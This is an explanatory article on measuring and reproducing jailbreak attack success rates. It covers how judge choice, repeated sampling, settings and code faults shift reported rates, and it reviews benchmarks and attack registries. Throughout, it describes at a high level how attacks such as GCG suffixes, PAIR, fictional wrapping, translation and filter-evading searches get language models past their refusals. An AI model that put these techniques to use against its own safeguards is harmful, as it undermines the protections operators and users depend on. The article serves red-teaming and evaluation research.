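# Reproducing and comparing jailbreak attack success rates for language models

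## Attack success rates and what it means to reproduce one

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse, such as help with fraud or malware. The usual measure of how well a jailbreak works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. Researchers use the ASR to argue that one attack is stronger than another, that one model resists attack better than another, or that a defence has made a model safer.

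Attack success rates grew out of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Red teamers often look only for examples, since a single working attack proves that a weakness exists. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teamers increasingly report rates and compare them, and comparing rates requires stronger evidence than showing that a weakness exists. Readers tend to take a rate of 80% as a fact about the attack in general, though it describes one set of prompts, one model and one way of counting successes.

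### From a request to a rate

Suppose a society of magicians runs a chatbot and has trained it never to explain how a trick works. A tester starts with the request "Explain the vanishing coin trick." This is the base prompt, the request before any attack. The target model is the chatbot together with everything that shapes its answers, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the limit on answer length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

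*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) splits an evaluation into three steps. First, the attack turns the base prompt into a test case, here by wrapping the question in fiction. Next, the target model answers the test case. It might write a short story in which a magician makes a coin vanish, without saying where the coin went. Last, a judge checks the answer against the base prompt and labels it a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would label the story a success because it contains none, while one that tests whether a reader could now perform the trick would label it a failure.

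The tester repeats this for 50 tricks, with one answer to each. If the phrase-matching judge records 40 successes, the ASR is 80%. If the stricter judge records 15 successes on the same 50 answers, the ASR is 30%. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i), \qquad R_i = L(\tau(P_i); \phi)$$

Here *n* is the number of base prompts and *P<sub>i</sub>* is one of them. The attack *τ* transforms the base prompt, and the target model *L* produces the response *R<sub>i</sub>* under the settings *φ*. The judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

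The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because it usually means the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. The two are equal when each request gets one response. They can differ when an attack gets ten tries at each of ten requests and one success is enough to count a request as broken. Ten successes in the hundred tries could then give a rate of 10%, if they all fell on one request, or 100%, if each fell on a different request.

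### What "80%" leaves open

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports an 80% attack success rate for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) against Vicuna, an open model from 2023. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that the attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. In the same experiment, it scored 3% against Llama 2. The rate therefore has to be reported with the name of the target model, and with many other details, because each symbol in the formula involves a choice that the formula doesn't show.

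An attack's success rate can depend on which version of it is run. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and tested more than one version. When they tuned a new string for each request, they broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of requests. A single string tuned on 25 requests together broke it on 84% of 100 new ones. The choice of requests matters too. Chao and colleagues believe their GCG figures were lower than earlier ones mainly because they chose harder requests and a more conservative judge.

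The number of tries per request can vary within one set of results. Zou and colleagues set GPT-3.5 to give the same answer each time, but they took eight answers per request from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. On GPT-3.5, their best single string succeeded on 47.4% of requests. When they tried several strings in turn on each request, the rate rose to 86.6%.

Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt for which the judge returns "true" when given the model's answer and the harmful goal, so changing the judge changes which prompts count as jailbreaks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models with an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests under phrase matching and on 2.7% under a language-model judge that checks for specific and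 convincing help. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The ASR also depends on the model's settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% when answers were judged by phrase matching, and earlier papers had not standardized that length.

These choices add up. Every figure below is for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

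| Study | Version of GCG | Base prompts | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One string per request, 500 steps | 100 from AdvBench | "Reasonable attempt" at the request | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues | One string for all requests, 500 steps | 100 new ones from AdvBench | "Reasonable attempt" at the request | 84% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Standard version | HarmBench | Trained classifier | 31.8% |
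| Chao and colleagues | One string per request, 500 steps | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B with instructions | 3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 steps | 50 from AdvBench | Phrase matching | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 steps | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3-30B with instructions | 18% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 steps | 50 from AdvBench | Trained classifier | 4% |

These rates can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Most of the rows differ in several respects, so nobody can tell how much each choice changed the rate. In the last three rows, however, Nguyen and colleagues changed only the judge, and the rate fell from 34% to 4%.

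AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG in 2023, gave researchers a shared set of 500 harmful requests but no shared judge or settings. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that there was no standard test suite and that each paper on a new attack or defence developed its own evaluation and criterion of success. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work and offered HarmBench, with 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed pipeline, as a replacement. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues released the same year, supplied a scoring method that gives a refusal zero and grades other answers by how specific and convincing they are. JailbreakBench added a public archive of attack prompts and a leaderboard. Studies in 2025 and 2026 examined the measurements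 themselves. Fang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), rebuilt 30 published attacks to see whether they could reproduce the published rates, while Chouldechova and colleagues asked when two rates can validly be compared. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges on the same human-labelled answers. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, named the lack of a complete, reproducible pipeline as a gap in its own earlier versions.

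### Four claims about one result

Someone who says that a jailbreak result "reproduces" may be making any of four claims:

- repetition: the same code, run again, gives the same number;
- reconstruction: another team gets the number from the published paper;
- generalisation: the finding holds on other prompts or other models;
- ranking: the number may stand beside another paper's number to show which attack or model is stronger.

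Attempts to repeat a reported attack success rate often fail. Chao and colleagues list three reasons from earlier work: researchers withheld their attack prompts, kept their code closed, or attacked commercial models that the provider kept changing. To make results easier to repeat, they archive the prompts and run the target models at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the answers. A rate can be wrong even if it repeats exactly. For example, the phrase-matching judge will wrongly label the story about the coin a success on every run.

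Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from their papers using a system of three language-model agents. One agent plans the implementation, one writes the code, and one checks the code line by line against the plan. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original authors' code. Under settings matched to each paper's, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates.

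Individual results were further from the published rates than that average suggests. They ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The procedure also raised the average, because attacks that fell more than 10 points short got an extra round of repair and attacks that overshot did not.

A smaller test on five of the attacks shows how much a result can depend on details found only in the code. The papers reported a mean ASR of 77.0%. The agents reached 66.5% when working from the text of the papers alone, and 86.3% when they could also read the original code. (Fang and colleagues chose the five partly for their large overshoots, so the gap is probably wider than usual.) The extreme case is GTA, a multi-turn attack that needs a lot of supporting code. Its paper reported 100%, which the agents matched with the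 code, but they reached only about 51% from the text alone. A result like this may well pass repetition, because the code preserves the details, but it fails reconstruction from the paper. The evidence on repetition is indirect, because the agents read the code without running it.

A reproduction also fails if its success rate overshoots the published one. Fang and colleagues measured 88% for SATA-MLM, an attack that disguises key words in the request, compared with a published 68%. They attribute the increase partly to stronger retries in their version. Stronger retries make it a different attack, so anyone who uses the rebuilt version as a baseline isn't comparing against the attack its inventors ran.

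JAIL-CON-CIT, another attack that disguises the request, was successfully reconstructed but did not generalise across models. Its published success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 92.0%, and the rebuilt version reached 90.6%. Fang and colleagues then ran it on AdvBench prompts against ten models, using the same judge throughout. It scored 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. The reconstruction was sound, but the published figure applied only to GPT-4o and was no basis for expecting a similar rate on other models.

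Ranking can fail even when a finding replicates. Generation Exploitation, a method by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, leaves the request unaltered and draws many answers to it under varied settings. Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding that a model which refuses once may comply if asked repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a different benchmark and drew 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts, compared with the 31% that the benchmark's own paper reported for a single answer under a similar judge. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests from the same model at an ordinary temperature, and the rate rose from zero to 50% under their language-model judge.

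Huang and colleagues ranked their method, Generation Exploitation, above GCG because it scored 89% on Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues reject that conclusion because the 89% counts a request as broken on the best of 392 answers, while the 31% is based on one answer per request. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger attack, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, taken from the 500 strings its search goes through to reach the final one.

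## When two attack success rates can be compared

The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG is invalid because their attack success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues use cases like this to develop a general test for whether two rates can be compared, which they explain using the example of a clinical trial.

Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. Three years later, 65% of patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages are facts about the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients, whom the researchers never observed. The 65% is an estimate of the survival rate among everyone who might receive the new treatment. That rate, which is what the researchers want to know, is called the estimand.

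The doctor's conclusion could still be wrong. The new treatment might have severe side effects, and survival measures only part of what "better" means. Or the researchers might have compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. A larger trial wouldn't fix that, because patients have less time to die in two years than in three. Medical researchers would hardly make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak researchers often make its equivalent, for example by comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer.

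### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand of an attack success rate through a threat model, a statement of the kind of attack that the researchers are studying. It has three parts, which the magicians' chatbot can illustrate:

- success criteria, the rule for which answers count as a success. The magicians might decide that an answer succeeds if a reader could perform the trick after reading it;
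- a goal distribution, the whole population of harmful requests that the result is supposed to cover, such as every trick that a member of the audience might ask about;
- conditions, meaning what the attacker knows, can access and may spend. An outsider who can send one message works under different conditions from one who can send a thousand.

In an actual test, a judge stands in for the success criteria, and a list of perhaps 100 base prompts stands in for the goal distribution. For an attack that gets one answer per request, the estimand is

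$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s\big(L(\tau(P);\phi);\,P\big) = 1 \,\right]$$

Here *𝒟* is the goal distribution and *s* is the success criteria, applied without error. The other symbols are as in the formula for the ASR. If the attack gets *K* answers per request and needs only one success, the estimand becomes the probability that at least one of the *K* answers meets the criteria, which is a different and usually larger quantity.

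Researchers can compare two attack success rates if the rates meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the difference between the two estimands would bear on the claim if we knew both exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its own estimand accurately. Error bars only account for chance in the sample, so they don't show that either condition is met.

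Accurate measurement doesn't help if the definition of a harmful answer is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting rates would have nothing to do with safety.

One of their experiments shows how a conclusion can turn on the choice of estimand. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some generation settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B by drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each setting. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers, however, rose with temperature. Hotter settings lowered the chance of success on many requests, but they also gave a small chance to many requests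 that had previously had almost none, and over 49 tries a small chance adds up. So for most of the range, a higher temperature helps an attacker who can keep asking and makes little difference to one who asks once. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate rose more clearly.)

Comparisons within a single paper can fail in the same way. Researchers often report rates by type of harm and conclude, for example, that a model is more vulnerable to requests for adult content than to requests about crime. But nobody has matched the requests for difficulty, so those in one category may be much harder than those in the other. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category came from real use of the model, because it would then show which kind of harmful request the model more often complies with in practice.

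### The case for a shared procedure

If different procedures cause so much trouble, an obvious remedy is for everyone to use the same one. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. An attack success rate depends on the measuring procedure as well as on the attack and the model.
2. Researchers use different procedures in different papers.
3. So a gap between two papers' rates mixes differences in procedure with differences in robustness, meaning how well the models resist attack.
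4. Fixing one procedure for everyone removes the mixture, so that any remaining gap reflects robustness.

The same argument applies to the strength of attacks. Good evidence supports the first two steps, but the last one is overstated.

### How much the procedure matters

Nguyen and colleagues conducted the broadest test of the first premise, running eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests for every attack and model, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They judged the answers in three ways: by phrase matching, by the trained classifier that Huang and colleagues built for Generation Exploitation, and by Qwen3-30B, a larger language model following StrongREJECT's written instructions.

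The table gives the mean rate over the three models, so each percentage covers 150 pairs of a request and a model.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Answers generated per request | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates it into a less widely used language | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Has a second model revise it after each answer | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
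| Rewriting | Has the target model rephrase it repeatedly | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | Wraps it in layers of fiction | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | Adds a string found by automated search | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a prompt by genetic search | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | Rephrases it with persuasion techniques | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
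| In-context attack | Puts examples of compliance before it | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| None | Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under phrase matching and under the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Differences in strictness alone don't explain this, because DeepInception has no successes under the classifier but ranks second under Qwen3-30B.

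Four of the attacks produced several answers per request, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the thesis behind their paper doesn't fully specify which of those answers each judge received. Some of the differences between judges in those rows may therefore come from the choice of answer. But the other four attacks produced only one answer per request, and changing the judge still changes DeepInception's success rate from 66.0% to zero.

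Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate under all three judges, but changing the judge can also change how models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing which model looked safer.

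Reading down a column of the table is riskier than reading across a row, because the attacks had different numbers of tries. To test how much this matters, Nguyen and colleagues reran two of the attacks on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the main experiment, DeepInception got one answer per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. In the rerun, DeepInception got five answers per request and rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

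Neither result shows which attack is stronger. The new set-up caps both attacks at five answers, but rewriting also calls the model to rephrase the request and check for refusals, so the two still use different amounts of computation. The new set-up also cut rewriting from five starting points to one and removed most of its tries, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

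The choice of judge also changed the measured success rate when Nguyen and colleagues used no attack and asked Llama 2 for 100 answers to each request, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. The rate had been zero with a single answer. With 100 answers, it was 50% under Qwen3-30B, 80% under the classifier and 100% under phrase matching. After reading the answers themselves, they estimated the rate at about 42%, but they describe this estimate as informal and subjective. Some of the answers that phrase matching counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

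Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. Another possible explanation, which they leave open, is that sampling more answers produces more nonsense that the judge mistakes for harmful answers. The manual estimate is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, but it comes from an informal reading without fixed criteria.

The study is also limited to three small models, two of them from 2023, and 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment, so they don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of DeepInception and AutoDAN under Qwen3-30B, since the two differ by one success in 150.

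The main judge, Qwen3-30B, is a greater worry because nobody has checked its labels in this study against independent human ones, and the original tests of StrongREJECT used a different model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was judging attacks it had helped build. It ranked the persuasive prompts first and gave Vicuna's answers to them the highest possible score on all 50 requests. The attack may work that well on Vicuna, but a perfect score from an unvalidated judge is a reason to read the answers. Nguyen and colleagues add that the scoring code still needs checking because the thesis's formula omits a step.

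These weaknesses cast doubt on the individual rates, but they barely weaken the premise, which requires only that the procedure makes a large difference. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) also supports the premise. It kept the judge and the 100 HarmBench requests fixed and varied only the attacks' own settings. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's rate ranged from 17% to 69% over nine combinations of prompt template and number of rounds. With three rounds, it ranged from 53% to 69% depending on the template. For bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then asks the question in that code, the rate ranged from zero to 81% over 36 settings.

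### How procedures differ between papers

When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, they had to match each paper's dataset, target model, attack parameters and, where possible, judge. These set-ups differed too much for the published rates to be compared with one another, so they then had to rerun all the attacks on one dataset with one judge.

Differences in definition are harder to spot because researchers use the same name for different quantities. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines the attack success rate as successes divided by total attempts. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

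More specific terms can also be ambiguous. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one team uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best version. Suppose an attack has two versions, and one succeeds on the first four of ten requests and the other on the next four. The Top-1 rate is 80% by the first definition and 40% by the second. The gap can be large in practice too. In results from Maple and colleagues, with three rounds on Mistral-7B, PAIR's best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of its three templates succeeded on 88%.

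Readers often can't tell which definition applies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Readers usually have no other measure to use instead, since 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed assessed attacks by success rate alone.

### What a gap between two papers contains

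A gap between two papers' attack success rates usually reflects differences in procedure as well as robustness, but a difference in procedure is not always a fault. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a system has to work in both English and French. Researchers need a different test for each language, but the results can still be comparable if both tests apply the same definition of toxic speech. The tests must share an estimand, the quantity they are meant to estimate. Similarly, if two chatbots expect input in different formats, sending both exactly the same text would put one at an unfair disadvantage.

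The third premise therefore needs a small correction. Procedures confuse a comparison when they change the estimand or add an error that differs between the two sides. Readers can rarely separate these effects from the rest of the difference afterwards. For instance, they would need the label of every answer to recalculate a best-of-392 rate as a single-answer rate, and papers seldom provide those labels. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

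### What a shared procedure leaves unsettled

A shared procedure removes some of the confusion. If every attack gets five tries at the same requests, none can score higher by taking fifty. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can mislead even if researchers standardise everything, because the same judge may make different mistakes on different models.

Two equally unsafe models can get different attack success rates even when the procedure is identical and the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose each model gives 100 answers, 50 of them harmful, and the judge labels 80 of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the reported rate is 60% and the first model appears 14 points safer. Something similar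 has happened with a real model. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error the judges rarely made on other models.

Judge errors can change how attacks rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran four attacks and a plain-request baseline on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers. It then tested four widely used judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. When the paper adjusted the attack success rates for answers the judge had wrongly flagged, Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request, went from the highest rate to the lowest in one comparison.

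Those accuracy figures probably make the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The published breakdown also mistakenly gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total, when they are 22%. The objection still holds if the judges are better than coin flips, as long as their errors differ from one attack or model to another. The change in Best-of-N's position suggests that these errors can differ enough to reorder a ranking.

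Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, and correcting the success rates where the judge's errors differ significantly. That would address the judge's errors but not faults in a shared set of prompts, such as "harmful" requests that are harmless.

A shared procedure also has to specify each attack's settings, and the choice can decide which attack ranks higher. Maple and colleagues tested bijection learning and PAIR on Mistral-7B with the same requests and judge. With each attack at its best settings, bijection learning beat PAIR by 81% to 69%. Averaged over all the settings they tried, PAIR won by 39.7% to 15.9%. The best-settings figure suits someone worried about a skilled attacker who has time to tune the attack, while the average is closer to what an attacker would get by picking one of those settings at random. Researchers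 have to decide which figure they need before they set the procedure.

Even a well-chosen procedure can stop producing comparable scores without anyone changing it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer who tests a system on a fixed benchmark and tests a new version on it some months later. By then, the benchmark's questions are in the new version's training data. The second score partly reflects what the system saw in training, so the two scores no longer measure the same thing.

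## Attack registries

A shared procedure has to specify the attack as well as the prompts and the judge. An attack's published name is rarely specific enough. "GCG", for example, refers to more than one version of the search. An attack registry is a shared catalogue that links each attack name to one versioned implementation with stated parameters, so two researchers who report the same entry should have run the same program.

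### Registries, taxonomies, archives and leaderboards

Besides registries, researchers organise attacks in taxonomies, archives and leaderboards. Suppose a tester attacks the magicians' chatbot by wrapping requests in fiction. A registry would hold the program that writes the stories, and a taxonomy would record the type of attack. An archive would hold the finished stories and the chatbot's answers, and a leaderboard would list the attack's success rate beside those of other attacks. Another tester who wants to try the attack on a new trick would need the program, which only the registry would hold.

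In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a taxonomy as version 0.7 of its work on jailbreaks and stressed that it wasn't releasing a benchmark. The taxonomy's developers, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, cover attacks that fit in a single message and divide them into four branches:

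- perturbation, where the attacker changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning;
- encoding abuse, where the attacker hides the request in a code or an unusual format;
- overt carriers, where the attacker openly tells the model to drop its rules or to play a character who has none;
- composition and ordering, where the attacker arranges harmless and harmful text within one message.

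Each prompt must go into exactly one category, so that two people who sort the same prompt choose the same category. The taxonomy leaves out prompts that mix several techniques when no technique clearly dominates. Its categories describe how an attack works, not the type of harm, so a request for malware and a request for help with fraud go in the same category if the attacker disguised them in the same way.

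A taxonomy helps researchers choose a balanced set of attacks. Suppose a model complies with 10% of role-play attacks and 50% of encoded ones. Its attack success rate would be 18% on a test with 80 role-play prompts and 20 encoded ones, but 30% on a test with 50 of each. Maple and colleagues warn that well-known styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections, so a model may seem to have improved when only the mix of attacks has changed.

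A prompt's category doesn't identify the program that produced it, because many programs can produce encoded prompts and a single program can produce prompts in several categories. PAIR's prompts, for example, can fall into several categories because a helper model writes them freely. Version 0.7 did not include audited attack code, which was deferred to version 1.0.

JailbreakBench includes both an archive and a leaderboard. Chao and colleagues started the archive with prompts from four attacks, including a template from Jailbreak Chat, a website that later went offline. Anyone can submit prompts from a new attack, with any parameters, so entries on the leaderboard can represent very different amounts of effort. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 80% of requests with about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 69% with an average of 34. The leaderboard shows the number of queries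 as well as the success rate.

### What an entry has to fix

A registry entry has to specify at least the attack's name, the version of its code, its parameters, any helper models and the rule for when it stops. The name alone isn't enough. For example, two teams reported results for PAIR using different helper models to write and revise the prompts, and one team allowed ten times as many attempts per request. Chao and colleagues used the open model Mixtral as the helper and allowed 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds each, or 90 queries per request. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B and allowed at most nine answers from the target model per request.

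The stopping rule matters because many attacks contain their own judge. PAIR keeps revising a prompt until its internal judge reports a success. If that judge is too lenient, the attack stops early and returns a prompt that a stricter judge will reject. Using the benchmark's judge inside the attack could instead inflate the measured success rate, because the attack could exploit that judge's mistakes. Chao and colleagues therefore forbid submitted attacks from using it.

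An entry should also include anything the attacker prepared in advance. One attack in JailbreakBench, which searches at random for a string to add to a hand-written template, needed only two queries per request on Vicuna. That count excludes the queries the attack's inventors used to improve the template and find a good starting string.

Helper models are the hardest part to keep constant, because a company can take its model offline even if the registry has stored the attack's code. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt an attack called ABJ, the provider of its default helper was no longer available, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead. A registry entry can at least record the substitution, so that readers can treat the result as coming from a new version of the attack.

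### Replaying prompts and rerunning attacks

An archive lets researchers replay an attack by sending its saved prompts to a model again, which tests whether the model resists those particular prompts. Replaying takes little compute and should give nearly the same result each time against an unchanged open model. A registry lets researchers rerun the attack program, which searches for new prompts against a new model. This tests whether the model resists a method that can adjust to it.

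The JailbreakBench results include attacks that replay existing prompts. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Chao and colleagues couldn't run it on OpenAI's closed models. Instead, they replayed strings found by attacking Vicuna, with success rates of 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. The template from Jailbreak Chat worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to either OpenAI model. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so popular. A model can therefore score zero on a replayed prompt and still be vulnerable to a new attack of the same kind.

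Replaying is especially risky for testing defences. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks prompts whose wording a language model finds improbable. When Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of Vicuna and replayed the prompts they had found without it, GCG's rate fell from 80% to 3%. PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary English, stayed at 69%. But the GCG strings came from a search that had no reason to avoid odd wording. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for strings that look more natural, and the 3% doesn't show how often that would work. Chao and colleagues call such a result a lower bound on what the strongest attack could achieve. (It is a lower bound only if the judge hasn't mistaken harmless answers for successes.)

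This problem explains why JailbreakBench and HarmBench treat attack code differently. Mazeika and colleagues wanted HarmBench to compare existing attacks, which earlier comparisons overlapped too little to rank. They warn that running another team's published code isn't enough for a fair comparison, because details such as answer length would still differ. HarmBench therefore runs 18 attack methods through one pipeline, against 33 target models and defences. Chao and colleagues wanted JailbreakBench to support attacks adapted to a particular defence. They standardised how to test defences but left attack code open, since they expected a good attack on one defence to differ from a good attack on another.

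Fixed code allows a fair comparison between attacks, but it tests a defence only against an attacker who never adapts. A registry can support both fair comparison and testing against adaptive attackers if each adapted attack gets its own entry, which names the original attack. A researcher could then report separate results for standard GCG and a version built to pass a defence's filter.

### Faults in attack code

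A registry that keeps an attack's code unchanged also keeps any mistakes in it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox of twelve attacks, reports faults in existing code that can change the measured success rate.

Some faults involve tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. GCG searches directly for a sequence of tokens, but an ordinary user can only type text, which software then splits into tokens. Some sequences that GCG finds can't be produced from any text. Earlier programs tried to filter these out by converting the attack string to text and back and checking that the tokens were unchanged. But they checked the string on its own. In use, it sits next to the request and to hidden markers that separate the speakers, and the software may merge characters across those boundaries.

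The toolbox checks the whole conversation instead. Over 3,000 runs of GCG, it caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier programs, and these affected 94% of the runs. Up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older check were impossible to type.

Other programs put spaces in the wrong place or used the wrong marker for the end of a turn. Correcting these faults together with the token check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, requests and algorithm. A faulty program can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The comparison doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

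Programs often send a model several requests at once to save time. This can also change the answers, even when the model has no deliberate randomness, because requests of different lengths can disturb one another. With widely used software, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers to grouped requests matched its answers to the same requests sent alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox's correction raised this to 71%.

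These corrections are a reason to number the versions of each attack. A rate measured with faulty code still describes the faulty version. If researchers update the code, they need to rerun their baselines before comparing old results with new ones.

### Jailbreak Foundry

Attack code also goes out of date because new attacks appear faster than engineers can add them by hand. Fang and colleagues presented Jailbreak Foundry, a system that automates this work, at ICML 2026. It combines a way of turning papers into code with a registry and a common harness, which runs attacks on target models and saves the results.

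Every attack in the registry is a module with the same interface. It takes a base prompt, returns the attack, and declares its parameters with their types and default values. The harness finds the module by name, calls the target model and passes the answer to a judge. Because attack modules can't contain scoring code, researchers can change the judge without touching the attack. Sharing code also makes the attacks shorter to implement. For the 22 attacks with published code, Fang and colleagues reduced 22,714 lines to 9,549, mainly by removing each project's own code for running experiments. But a fault in the shared code can affect every attack.

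To add an attack, the system converts the paper to plain text and looks for the original authors' code. A planning agent then lists the attack's steps, prompts and default settings, and a coding agent writes the module and tests it until it runs. An auditing agent accepts the module only if it matches the plan completely. Otherwise, it sends back corrections, up to a fixed number of rounds. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes.

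The auditing agent never runs the module. It checks the module mainly against the plan and consults the original code only where the plan leaves a choice open, so a bad plan can pass the audit. Fang and colleagues tested this indirectly by having a different model, Kimi-K2.5, write the plan. The attack success rate for GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. With no plan, it was 94%. They ran each combination only once, but a drop that large suggests that plan quality matters a great deal for complicated attacks.

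Jailbreak Foundry isn't yet a complete registry in the sense used here. Fang and colleagues list versioned releases as future work, along with tests to check that a new release still reproduces old results. Without versions, a repaired module keeps the same name even if its success rate changes. Jailbreak Foundry also excludes attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG.

### How closely the rebuilt attacks match

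For the 30 rebuilt attacks, Fang and colleagues report a mean difference of +0.26 points from the published success rates and a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points. Three of the differences in their table are wrong. Subtracting the published rate from the rebuilt one gives +1.8 for QueryAttack, not +1.2; −4.2 for RTS-Attack, not −2.2; and −9.5 for TrojFill, not −6.3. Recalculating from the rates leaves the mean difference at +0.26 but raises the mean absolute difference to 5.9.

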